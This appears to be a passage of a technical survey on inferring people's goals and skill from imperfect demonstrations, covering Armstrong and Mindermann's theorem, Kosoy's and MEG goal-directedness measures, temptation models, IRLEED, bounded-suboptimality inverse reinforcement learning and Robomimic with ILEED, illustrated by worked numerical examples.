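The theorem is about what people do, and leaves open what an observer could learn from how they decide what to do. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may love him, want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his manner that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

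Suppose that Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who read the code could tell which version was trying to win the money, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. If Alice were human, the observer would first have to find the equivalent variables in her brain.

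### Assumptions that people already share

Armstrong agrees in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that, in practice, people who know Alice could work out her goals by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she does when she catches sight of his cards. He argues that this works only because people bring assumptions about one another to what they see. There is a possible Alice who loves Bob but acts in every situation exactly as the Alice who wants his money would. We never consider her because she doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

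Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and we can't get them from observation alone. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. For example, they agree about when somebody is angry, and that being drunk makes people act less rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity.

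Armstrong proposes extracting these assumptions from people and building them into the machine. He describes learning people's values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Nobody would need to derive the right assumptions from first principles, and once a machine had them, it could apply them to anyone.

A reader's comment on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objects that a machine would have to use people's behaviour to infer how they interpret each other, so their interpretations are exactly as ambiguous as their goals. Armstrong concedes that extracting the assumptions people use to interpret each other is no easier than extracting their preferences. He proposes to use people's internal mental models as well as their behaviour. When people think about a situation, they form a mental model of it and label some outcomes as better than others. Armstrong treats these labels as the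 raw material of preferences. Two people who behave identically might have different labels, so the theorem no longer applies.

The same reader replied that neuroscience can't yet identify such models and labels, and that somebody would still have to decide which ones count. When Alice imagines what Bob wants, for example, her brain contains his labels as well as her own. Armstrong placed the use of neuroscience at the science-fiction end of the range. His remedy shows that the theorem doesn't make the problem hopeless, but researchers can't use it yet. For now, those who write algorithms to jointly infer goals and expertise choose an assumption themselves.

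### Building skill into the definition

Another reply makes competence part of what it means to have a goal. It comes from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agency. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, describe agents that reason about which computations the physical universe carries out. From this point of view a person is one of those computations, and an observer can ask how good it is at achieving any particular goal. Kosoy measures this by comparing the person's policy π with policies drawn at random:

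g(π, U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy achieves at least as much of U as π does]

Here U is a candidate utility function (a reward function for whole courses of events), and the formula compares policies by the utility they achieve on average. If half of all random policies do at least as well as the person, g is 1 bit. If one in 1,024 does, g is 10 bits. The observer then weighs each candidate by its simplicity and by this score:

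weight of U ∝ 2^(−K(U)) × 2^(g(π, U))

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. A candidate's net score is g minus K, and each extra bit of net score doubles the candidate's weight.

Suppose "pack the tray in few moves" takes 6 bits to state, and the worker packs faster than all but one in 1,024 random policies. Suppose also that her behaviour takes 16 bits to describe in full, and that random policies turn up more often the simpler they are. Some candidates then score as follows:

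| Candidate goal | Length K | Score g | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few moves | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Many moves | about 6 | about 0 | about −6 |
| Doing exactly what she did | about 16 | about 16 | about 0 |
| Nothing | about 0 | 0 | about 0 |

Wanting few moves comes out 16 times as likely as wanting to do exactly what she did, and about a thousand times as likely as wanting many moves. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change g, because it doesn't change how the policies rank. So the measure deals with the goal fitted to her behaviour, the opposite goal, the absence of a goal, and the scale of the utility function.

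Kosoy's formula can do this because it doesn't penalise the planner's complexity. In Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison, the true explanation is long because it has to include a full account of the worker's biases. Kosoy's formula replaces that account with a single number, g. The worker's mistakes reduce g, but nobody has to describe them.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because the formula adds the assumption that people tend to be good at getting what they want. Nothing in the worker's behaviour supports that assumption. If she wanted to waste moves and failed every time, her row of scores would look the same, and the observer would confidently infer the wrong goal.

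The assumption is at least mild, since it requires her only to do better than random policies overall. An observer who didn't know the rules of chess and saw only the position in which six players in ten lose the game by capturing a pawn might decide that chess players want to lose. But over whole games, even weak players beat opponents who move at random, so the goal of winning would score far higher than the goal of losing.

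The result also depends on which policies count as random, which the formula doesn't specify. The simplest choice is a policy that tosses a coin at every decision. Suppose the worker makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 of them right. A coin tosser does at least as well about once in 1.8 billion attempts, so g is about 31 bits, and subtracting the 6-bit length of the goal leaves 25. For a utility function that rewards only her exact sequence of decisions, g is 100 bits. Its length is 6 bits for the goal plus about 69 bits to list which decisions she got wrong, so subtracting it also leaves 25. The observer therefore can't tell whether she was aiming for few moves or for the exact sequence of decisions she made.

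If her errors follow a pattern, as errors caused by a false belief do, the wrong answer scores best. For example, she might make the same mistake whenever a part is red, and a rule like this might describe all 20 errors in 10 bits. The fitted utility function then takes 16 bits and nets 84, so the observer concludes that she made the errors on purpose.

Giving simple policies a higher probability of being drawn removes this advantage. A random policy then matches hers with a probability of about 2 to the power −16, so the fitted utility function scores 16, loses 16 for its complexity and nets nothing, as in the table. But once a program has a model of the task, the instruction "find the policy that serves this goal best" adds only a few bits to the length of the goal. If such programs count as simple, random policies will often be excellent, and no goal can net more than those few bits, however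 skilled the person is. Kosoy has explored measures of complexity that count computing time as well as length, so that a program that finds the best policy by trying every one no longer counts as simple. The 4 bits in the table then represent the work of getting from the goal to the behaviour, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by skill.

A systematic mistake can still look like a goal if the goal is simple enough. Suppose a weak chess player wants to win but is too greedy for pieces. "Win the game" takes 6 bits to describe, and she beats all but one in 1,024 random policies at it, which counts for 10 bits, so its net score is 4. "Capture as many pieces as possible" takes 5 bits, and she beats all but one in 4,096 at it, which counts for 12 bits, so its net score is 7. The observer would then consider capturing pieces eight times as likely to be her goal as winning. An observer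 needs to avoid mistaking a weakness for a goal in this way.

The observer must also decide whose beliefs to use when averaging a policy's utility over possible worlds. The worker who wrongly thinks that the bench has room for one part will look unskilled if the observer uses its own beliefs and skilled if it uses hers. Using hers requires the observer to infer her beliefs as well as her goal.

Kosoy intends the measure for a machine that has to find out what its user wants. The machine would search its model of the world for the computation that corresponds to the user, then weigh candidate goals for that computation. Researchers don't yet know how to locate a person's computation inside a neural network's learned model.

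### Goals that predict behaviour

Kosoy's measure scores how well someone achieves a goal, while a related line of work considers how well the goal predicts what they do. This work goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formalises this idea by comparing two descriptions of a system. A "device" is a mapping from inputs to outputs, much like a planner without a goal, while an "agent" has beliefs and goals. The paper's agents choose the best action most of the time and otherwise act at random, so the model cannot represent someone who reliably chooses the worst.

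*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which does include such people. The measure uses the most random policy at each level of success for a given utility function. For a single decision, each of these is again a Boltzmann policy with some value of β. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the policy among these that best predicts the actual behaviour, minus the accuracy of random guessing.

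Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and heads towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, or 0.69, which is half the earlier value of 1.39 because the difference in reward is now 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this policy is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. MEG adds up over decisions, so a hundred such choices by the first mouse give odds of more than 200 million to 1 against a coin toss.

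Doubling all the rewards doesn't change MEG, because a new β is fitted for each utility function. In systems that leave β at 1, a mouse that always reaches the cheese would appear more strongly directed at a goal worth twice as much, even though its behaviour was the same.

MEG doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative, so the mouse that approaches the cheese 80% of the time gets 0.19 for wanting the cheese and 0.19 for wanting to avoid it. They defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be accidental, and a mouse that always misses the cheese isn't missing it by accident. They also mention the simple correction of giving MEG a minus sign whenever the policy does worse than a random one. This separates the two goals, but it relies on Kosoy's assumption that agents that want something do better than chance at getting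 it. The same ambiguity returns when people supply misleading labels, because a labeller who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour. This allows the perfect-planner explanation again, because any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up. Their results therefore depend on which outcomes the observer includes, and a mouse that cares about something else will seem only weakly goal-directed.

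The researchers tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid, where a simulated agent has to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff while wind pushes it towards the edge. The agent made between 10% and 90% of its moves at random. As this share grew, MEG fell towards zero, both for the true goal and for the best-fitting one. In a second test, the agent always acted optimally, and the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. MEG for the true goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high, but that goal was the wrong one, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to want only those. Similarly, an observer might decide that a worker who always takes parts from the nearest container prefers that container.

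MEG can't always distinguish means from ends either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will appear at least as directed at the step as at the outcome. Suppose the worker clears the bench only so that a colleague can use it, and this is her only way of helping him. She will appear to care about the bench at least as much as about the colleague. The difference matters for a robot meant to help her, because she has no reason to want the bench cleared on days when the colleague is away.

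Computing MEG also requires the observer to try other policies in the same environment and see what happens, so a recording of someone's behaviour is not enough. The calculation may be impractical for large problems.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. One of their objections is that the observer has to choose how finely to describe the goal being tested. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or simply not to be hungry. They conclude that a measure like MEG measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and nothing about the system independent of the model. An observer who wants to help the mouse makes a normative assumption of Armstrong's kind by choosing one of the three descriptions.

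They also object that these measures conflate having a goal with being able to reach it. A low MEG may mean that the mouse doesn't care for cheese, or that it has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that separates the two. The researcher measures an agent's abilities in controlled tests, works out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and then checks how close the agent comes to it when free to act. A shortfall in the last step indicates a lack of willingness rather than skill.

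The method works if the agent does its best in the tests, but it may not. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, two mice compete for one piece of cheese. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether its rival can't smell it or is bluffing. A mouse that bluffs while competing could also bluff during a test of its sense of smell.

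## Inferring goals and expertise together from imperfect demonstrations

A learner can infer someone's goal and skill together only if it assumes something it can't learn from behaviour alone. For example, it might assume that people tend to make certain mistakes, or that several demonstrators want the same thing. If the assumption is false, the learner can still predict people well while getting their goals wrong.

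### Mistakes that have a cause

The Boltzmann model treats every mistake as a random slip. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents an algorithm that also allows for mistakes caused by false beliefs or temptation. It assumes that the real cause of a person's mistakes is among these three.

They model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward worth U that is d steps away feels worth U / (1 + k·d) now, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels worth only $55. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they feel worth $3.44 and $3.23, but when the 30th day comes she will switch to the $100.

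Suppose lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 5. The café is six minutes away. One doughnut shop is three minutes away in another direction, and a second branch is on the way to the café, two minutes before it. With k = 1 and delays in minutes, the café feels worth 10/7 = 1.43 as she sets out, and the nearer doughnut feels worth 5/4 = 1.25. She therefore heads for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut feels worth 5 and the café 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call such a person "naive" because she didn't foresee her change of mind. A "sophisticated" person with the same tastes would take a longer route to avoid passing the shop.

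Someone who only wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop, so Alice's walk is evidence that she prefers the café. The walk also limits how strong that preference can be. If a doughnut is worth 5, she takes this walk only if the café is worth between 8.75 and 15. Below that range she goes straight to the nearer shop, and above it she walks past the second branch.

The algorithm works backwards from walks like this one. It starts with many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which places are open, impatience, foresight and random noise, all equally likely, and gives more weight to those that make the observed walk more probable.

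In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by a detour that avoided a doughnut shop. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% chose the café. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so people could have been evenly split, and the result is only weak support for the algorithm.

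Their other experiments are more informative. One group saw two earlier outings that suggested Alice liked the café, then saw her walk, and rated temptation as the best explanation. Another group of 31 saw the walk without that history and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs (for example, that she didn't know the nearer shop was open) and preferences more often than temptation. The algorithm ranked temptation lower too, because temptation explains the walk only for a narrow range of tastes.

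All these experiments used human judgement as the standard, because Alice was imaginary and her real preferences couldn't be checked. Agreement shows that the algorithm uses some of the assumptions people make about each other, which are the ones Armstrong hopes to extract, but not that those assumptions lead to correct inferences. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority.

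In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people with mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to their actions still act almost optimally according to those beliefs. A learner can estimate the beliefs from tasks whose goal it knows, then use them to interpret what a person does in tasks whose goal it doesn't know. In a study, 12 people steered a simulated spacecraft while the system inferred where each person was trying to go and applied the controls that would actually take the craft there. People flew better with this help.

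A robot could learn about the packing worker's false belief in the same way. It would first watch her fill a tray when it knew she wanted to use few moves. If she kept putting containers back, it would infer that she thinks the bench has room for only one part. This inference would help with the next task only if she still believed that.

Both methods require a researcher to decide in advance what kind of mistake to look for. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to avoid this by training a neural network to reproduce the demonstrator's planner, biases included. To separate the planner from the goal, they still had to assume either that the goal was known in some tasks or that the demonstrator was close to optimal. In tests on simulated people, learning the planner could give better results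 than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated planning, and this worsened the results more than learning the bias improved them. They suggest combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

### Skill as a number

Reducing all of a person's mistakes to one number discards information about their causes, but makes estimation much easier. In the 2019 packing study, where the goal was known, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues started with a bell-shaped distribution over values of β from 0.5 to 5, centred on 2.75, because they expected people to make a few errors but not act at random.

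Novices were easier to identify than experts because a poor choice shifts this distribution more than a good one. Suppose a novice chooses well half the time and an expert 95% of the time, as the two ends of that range roughly imply. Each good choice then favours "expert" by 1.9 to 1, and each poor choice favours "novice" by 10 to 1. One poor choice outweighs three good ones, so an observer has to watch an expert for a long time to be sure that no mistakes are coming.

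The researchers needed up to 30 actions to identify all the novices on an easy task, but only about 20 on a hard one. They suggest that a robot could propose a harder task to find out quickly how good its partner is. Their method lowered its estimate of skill more for poor choices near the end of a task than for poor choices near the start, which is hard to justify as a fact about skill.

In their 2020 paper, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues no longer assumed that the observer knows the goal. They simulated people steering a mobile robot by remote control across a floor with preferred roads, slow zones, busy areas and areas to avoid. Each person's reward function was a weighted sum of five features: path length and the rules for the four kinds of zone. The learner began with a list of 5 to 20 possible sets of weights and six possible skill levels. It first treated every combination as equally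 likely, then updated the probabilities after each trip.

The assumptions in this setup remove the ambiguities in the theorem. The weights can't be negative, and the researchers decided beforehand which features count as good or bad, so nobody in the model can want to drive through an area marked as one to avoid. Skill can't be negative either, so nobody reliably chooses the worst action. The researchers also fixed the total of the weights, which sets the scale for β.

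Under these conditions joint inference worked well. After 5 trips, the learner had placed most of the simulated people in the correct group: low, medium or high skill. Its estimates of the weights were good after about 15 trips, but after only 10 the inferred goals led to nearly the same behaviour as the true ones, because different weights can produce the same route. Novices were the hardest to measure. The learner classified them as novices, but after 20 trips it still couldn't tell the two lowest skill levels apart.

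A single number also assumes that a person is equally good at everything. The packing worker may be quick with most parts and hopeless with tiny screws. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces β with a function β(s) that depends on the situation s. The probability of a whole course of action is then proportional to

exp(−Σ β(s) · c(s))

where c(s) is the cost of being in situation s and the sum runs over the situations the person passes through. As with a single β, behaviour depends only on the product of skill and cost, so with one demonstrator the learner can't tell whether she handles screws carelessly or doesn't mind dropping them.

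Lerner proposes to separate skill from cost by observing several people who share one goal but are skilled in different situations. This also requires a restriction on how skill and cost can vary. If every situation had its own separate cost, the learner could double the cost of dropping screws and halve everyone's skill with them without changing its predictions. Lerner's model prevents this by making both skill and cost weighted sums of a few features, such as the size and weight of a part, so the learner can't change them freely in one situation alone.

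Lerner planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game but didn't run them. In the only result, which is preliminary, the method recovered the skill and cost weights of simulated agents in a simple grid. The model is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that it describes real people better than a model with a single β.

### Several people with one goal

Even people who want the same thing may have different ideas about how to get it. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced a method called IRLEED that allows for this. It builds on their earlier ILEED, which learns a policy and no reward. In IRLEED, demonstrator i follows a Boltzmann policy with precision β_i, but for a distorted reward:

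r_i(s, a) = r(s, a) + ε_i(s, a)

Here r is the true reward, which everyone shares, and ε_i is the demonstrator's own bias. A worker who drops parts has low precision, while a worker who wrongly thinks that returning containers saves time has a bias, which she may act on very precisely.

The algorithm looks for the shared reward r, and the biases and precisions, that make all the demonstrations most probable. When it updates r, it gives more weight to demonstrators with high precision. It lowers a demonstrator's precision if the model scores higher than the real person on that person's own distorted reward.

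Knowing that demonstrators share a goal doesn't determine which part of each person's reward r_i is the goal and which part is bias. The learner could add a point to the shared reward r for returning containers and subtract a point from everybody's bias, and every r_i would stay the same. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the best-fitting r is not unique and that they can't guarantee recovering the true one. In their grid-world experiment, the algorithm fitted the shared reward first and the biases afterwards. A bias that most demonstrators share will therefore tend to end up in the shared reward, just as weak chess players who vote on moves will still make the blunders they have in common.

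The tests mostly used biases that don't have this problem. In the grid world, the researchers gave five simulated demonstrators independent random biases that average to zero. Over 121 combinations of bias and precision, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better than those from standard inverse reinforcement learning, which treats all the demonstrations as coming from one person. In a simulated moon landing with biased and noisy demonstrators, IRLEED trained on recordings alone scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator. The same algorithm without the skill estimates scored 0.81 times as much as the best demonstrator, and ILEED scored 0.84 times as much.

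The researchers also combined recordings of human players of two Atari games with recordings of a trained program. Adding the human games raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in *Space Invaders* and from 8,049 to 9,336 in *Qbert*. The other two methods improved much less or got worse. But the human recordings came from screenshots with slightly different colours and timing, and on their own they were almost useless to every method. The experiment is therefore better evidence about combining mismatched sources than about estimating human skill. Each score is also an average of only five runs.

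### Declaring how good each demonstrator is

IRLEED has to estimate each demonstrator's skill while it works out what they want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a declared limit, ε_k, on how far each demonstrator k's total reward falls below the best possible. Here ε_k measures a shortfall, whereas ε in IRLEED is a bias. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all the declared limits and makes no assumption about why people fall short.

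Let d_k(s, a) be the share of time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. The rewards r(s, a) can't be negative and must add up to 1, which fixes their scale. A reward function stays in the set if there are numbers v(s) that satisfy two conditions:

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ r(s, a) d_k(s, a) ≤ ε_k, for every demonstrator k

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), for every situation s and action a

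Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, γ is the discount applied to each later step, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The second condition makes v(s) at least as large as the total reward the best behaviour could collect from s onwards. The first then requires the demonstrator's total to be within ε_k of the best. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so standard software can search the whole set.

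Suppose a warehouse handles red and blue parts in equal numbers, and a worker can either file each part in its slot or leave it on the bench. Filing is correct for both colours. Anna knows where red parts go and leaves blue ones on the bench, and Ben does the opposite. Each task is one part and one decision, so γ is 0. If the true reward for filing a part of either colour is ½, the best behaviour earns ½ on average, while Anna and Ben each earn ¼. We declare a limit of ¼ for both workers.

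Let x be how much better it is to file a red part than to leave it, and let y be the same for a blue part. Anna's limit rules out any y above ½, because she would then lose too much by leaving blue parts on the bench. But it allows x = 1 and y = 0, where only red parts matter and she is perfect. Ben's limit rules this out, because he would fall short by ½. With both limits, neither x nor y can be more than ½.

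Other reward functions also remain possible. One rewards all actions equally, so everyone performs perfectly under it. Another rewards only leaving parts on the bench, which would make Anna and Ben specialists in leaving parts there. To choose among the remaining candidates, Kim and colleagues take the reward function under which the demonstrators do best on average compared with a known-bad baseline policy. If the baseline is a worker who leaves everything on the bench, Anna and Ben's advantage over him is (x + y)/4. Neither x nor y can exceed ½, so the advantage is largest at x = y = ½, which is the true reward.

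The demonstrations show each action half the time for each colour, so filing has no majority. With three colours and three specialists, two workers in three would leave any given part on the bench. Someone who chose the most probable explanation, assuming the same β for everyone, would conclude that people want parts left there. With the correct limits and the same baseline, Kim and colleagues' method again assigns an equal share of the value to filing each colour.

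The result therefore depends on the baseline as well as on the limits. If the baseline were a worker who tossed a coin for each part, Anna and Ben would do no better than the baseline under any of the reward functions, so the researcher couldn't use the method to choose between them. Kosoy makes the same kind of assumption, that people do better at their goals than some other policy would, although here the researcher chooses that policy.

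Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. It shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's declared limit is smaller than her largest shortfall under any reward function still in the set. Ben's limit is ¼ and his largest shortfall is ½, so adding him shrinks it. There is also a simpler test that doesn't require searching the set:

ε_new < α / n

where α is the share of time that the new demonstrator spends on combinations of situation and action that nobody has shown before, and n is the number of combinations already shown. If she spends 20% of her time on new ones and the others have shown 20, a limit below 0.01 is enough to guarantee that the set shrinks. Demonstrators who do something new are the most useful, provided that they are reasonably good at it. As long as all the limits are true, the true reward function stays in the set.

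A smaller set isn't necessarily a good one, so they also bound what can go wrong. Their measure is the largest shortfall that the truly best behaviour d* has under any reward function left in the set. Call this the gap. The first bound is

gap ≤ min (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε)

where d and ε range over the demonstrators and all weighted averages of them, and ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the differences in how often d and d* take each action in each situation. If one demonstrator differs from the best behaviour 5% of the time, this sum is 0.1. If her limit is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.12. The bound is useful only if somebody, or some mixture of people, behaves almost optimally.

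Their second bound doesn't need anyone to be nearly optimal. It guarantees a gap of at most δ if some demonstrator exposes every reward function r̃ under which d* falls short by more than δ. Exposing r̃ means that there is a reward function r′ for which d* is the best behaviour and

(r̃ − r′) · (d* − d_k) > 0 and ε_k − δ ≤ shortfall of k under r′ ≤ ε_k

Under the first condition, switching from r′ to r̃ helps the best behaviour more than it helps demonstrator k. Under the second, her shortfall under r′ is already close to her limit. Her shortfall under r̃ therefore exceeds the limit, so r̃ can't be in the set. A group of specialists can satisfy these conditions even if each is good at only one thing, but their limits must be almost exact. Anna and Ben don't satisfy them, because the set still contains the reward for leaving parts on the bench, and their example works only because of the baseline.

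Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which are shortcuts. In one version, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an expert who knew them all. In another, each of the 20 demonstrators knew a different portal. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge answers to arithmetic problems that require a chain of calls to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls for the others.

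| Experiment | Measure | Declared limits, from one demonstrator to all | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portals, increasing knowledge | Shortfall of best behaviour (lower is better) | 0.428 to 0.002 | 0.594 to 0.330 |
| Portals, one specialist each | Shortfall of best behaviour (lower is better) | 0.389 to 0.043 | 0.564 to 0.550 |
| Arithmetic tools, one specialist each | How often the correct answer beats a nearly correct one | 63.7% to 75.2% | 32.3% on average |

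The maximum-likelihood method did worse on the arithmetic problems than a reward that treated all answers alike, which would have scored 50%. The three-colour example suggests why, since four in five demonstrators supplied a dummy call for any given tool. Adding more specialists barely improved the method's results in the grid either.

The comparison is less decisive than the table suggests. In the grid, the maximum-likelihood method used β = 1 for everybody instead of estimating skill, so the results don't show how IRLEED would have done. The winning method used both the limits and a baseline policy in the grid, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In the language-model experiment, the researchers measured only how well the reward ranked answers and did not train a model to produce high-reward answers.

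The method's main weakness is that someone has to supply the limits. Suppose we overrate Anna and assume she falls short by at most 0.1, when the true figure is 0.25. Her limit then rules out any y above 0.2. The method gives x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, which implies that blue parts matter less than half as much as red ones, because a worker as good as we assumed Anna to be wouldn't neglect anything important. Setting both limits to zero allows only the conclusion that nothing matters, while setting both to ½ leaves it unclear whether one colour matters or both.

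For cases where the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually, while monitoring performance on validation data and how badly the learned reward violates the limits. But measuring performance requires some independent knowledge of the goal. Nor can anyone detect an overrated demonstrator by checking whether the set of rewards is empty, because a reward that treats all actions alike satisfies every limit, however wrong the limits are.

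### What a wrong model of skill costs

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argue that a wrong model of how people choose can predict behaviour well and still produce the wrong values, which then mislead a machine in new situations. Evans and colleagues had already given the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model that correctly predicts each cigarette may still misrepresent this person as wanting to smoke.

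For example, suppose Alice ends up eating a doughnut for lunch on two days out of three and reaches the café on the third. A learner that accounts only for noise compares two explanations. Either she prefers doughnuts and chooses them two times in three, or she prefers the café and chooses it two times in three. Each doughnut favours the first explanation by 2 to 1, and each café visit favours the second by the same amount. The odds are 2 to 1 for doughnuts after three days and 1,024 to 1 after 30.

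The learner's predictions are accurate, and more data has made it almost certain. But if it has to order her lunch a day ahead, it will order a doughnut. She would have chosen the café, because the doughnut doesn't tempt her when both meals are equally far away.

In a simulation, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues gave the learner a wrong skill level and let it infer only the goal. The wrong level always came from a different group, so the learner might treat a novice as an expert. The resulting regret was about 100 times as large as with joint inference. They point out that many methods make this error with novices because they assume expert demonstrators. However, the factor of 100 comes from a large error in skill and a comparison with a learner that had the true answer among its candidates. The simulated people also followed the Boltzmann model exactly, so the experiment doesn't measure what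 happens when that model is wrong.

Giving the learner the wrong goal also made its estimates of skill worse, especially for people with medium or high skill. For novices, increasing the number of trips from 20 to 40 improved the estimates from joint inference, but not those from the learner with the wrong goal.

Joint inference helps only if the possibilities it considers include something close to the truth. When neither the person's true weights nor her true skill level was on the list, the average error in skill tripled and regret was about six times as large. A second version of the method searched a continuous range of weights and skill levels. It took longer to run, but for people missing from the list, the list-based version had about 2.5 times as much regret. Even the continuous version uses only the five features that the researchers chose. If someone took a long way round to keep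 the robot away from a sleeping child, both versions would rate her a poor driver.

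## Robots taught by operators of unknown skill

When researchers collect demonstrations for a robot, they usually tell the operators which task to do. The learner can then take the goal as given and needs only a policy that keeps the operators' good actions and leaves out their mistakes. To find that policy, it has to infer whose actions are good.

### Six operators with smartphones

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Robomimic, a collection of recordings that other researchers have since used to test their methods. Six people steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream in a web browser. In a task called Square, the arm must pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The researchers labelled the two experienced operators "better", the two adequate ones "okay"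 and the two inexperienced ones "worse". Each operator recorded 50 demonstrations.

According to the robomimic documentation, all 300 demonstrations succeeded, so the operators differed only in how they completed the task. On the Square task, the better operators needed 185 time steps on average, the okay ones 265 and the worse ones 357. Mandlekar and colleagues treat length as a rough measure of quality, but they didn't test the operators' skill separately. They also recorded 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator, who needed 151 steps on average.

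A robot trained by plain behavioural cloning on the single expert's demonstrations completed Square in 78.7% of trials. A robot trained on the six operators' demonstrations completed it in 52.7%, although it had 100 more demonstrations to learn from. The gap was smaller on easier tasks. Success at placing a can in a bin fell from 95.3% to 86.0%, and both robots lifted a cube in every trial.

Lack of skill explains only part of this loss. People use different strategies, and they choose their next movement partly because of what they have just done. A robot that considers only the present moment can't take that into account. When Mandlekar and colleagues gave the robot a memory of recent steps, its success rate on Square was 84.0% with the single expert's data and 78.0% with the mixed data. The memory also changed whether the weaker operators' demonstrations helped. Adding the worse operators'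 100 demonstrations to the better operators' 100 lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of cloning with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%.

All these figures are for the best version of each robot during training, averaged over three runs, so they flatter every method somewhat.

### How ILEED estimates expertise

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILEED, which learns a policy and estimates the operators' expertise at the same time. It requires a record of which operator gave each demonstration, but no ratings of their skill. The idea comes from statistical models of annotators.

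ILEED gives each situation s a list of numbers, or vector, f(s) that describes which skills the situation requires. It gives each operator i a vector w_i that describes how good they are at those skills. To get the operator's expertise level in that situation, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

ρ_i(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(s) · w_i))

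Suppose the two skills are gripping and aligning. Lowering the nut onto the rod takes only aligning, so its vector is (0, 1). Maria's vector is (0.5, 1.39) and Tom's is (2, −1.39), so Maria's expertise at lowering the nut is 0.8 and Tom's is 0.2. Picking up the nut takes only gripping, so its vector is (1, 0). Tom is better at this, with an expertise of 0.88 to Maria's 0.62.

The expertise level determines how often the operator follows the best policy π* and how often they act at random:

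π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / A

Here A is the number of available actions. If there are four and one is always best, Maria takes it with probability 0.8 + 0.2/4, or 85%, because a random choice is also right one time in four. Tom takes it with probability 0.2 + 0.8/4, or 40%.

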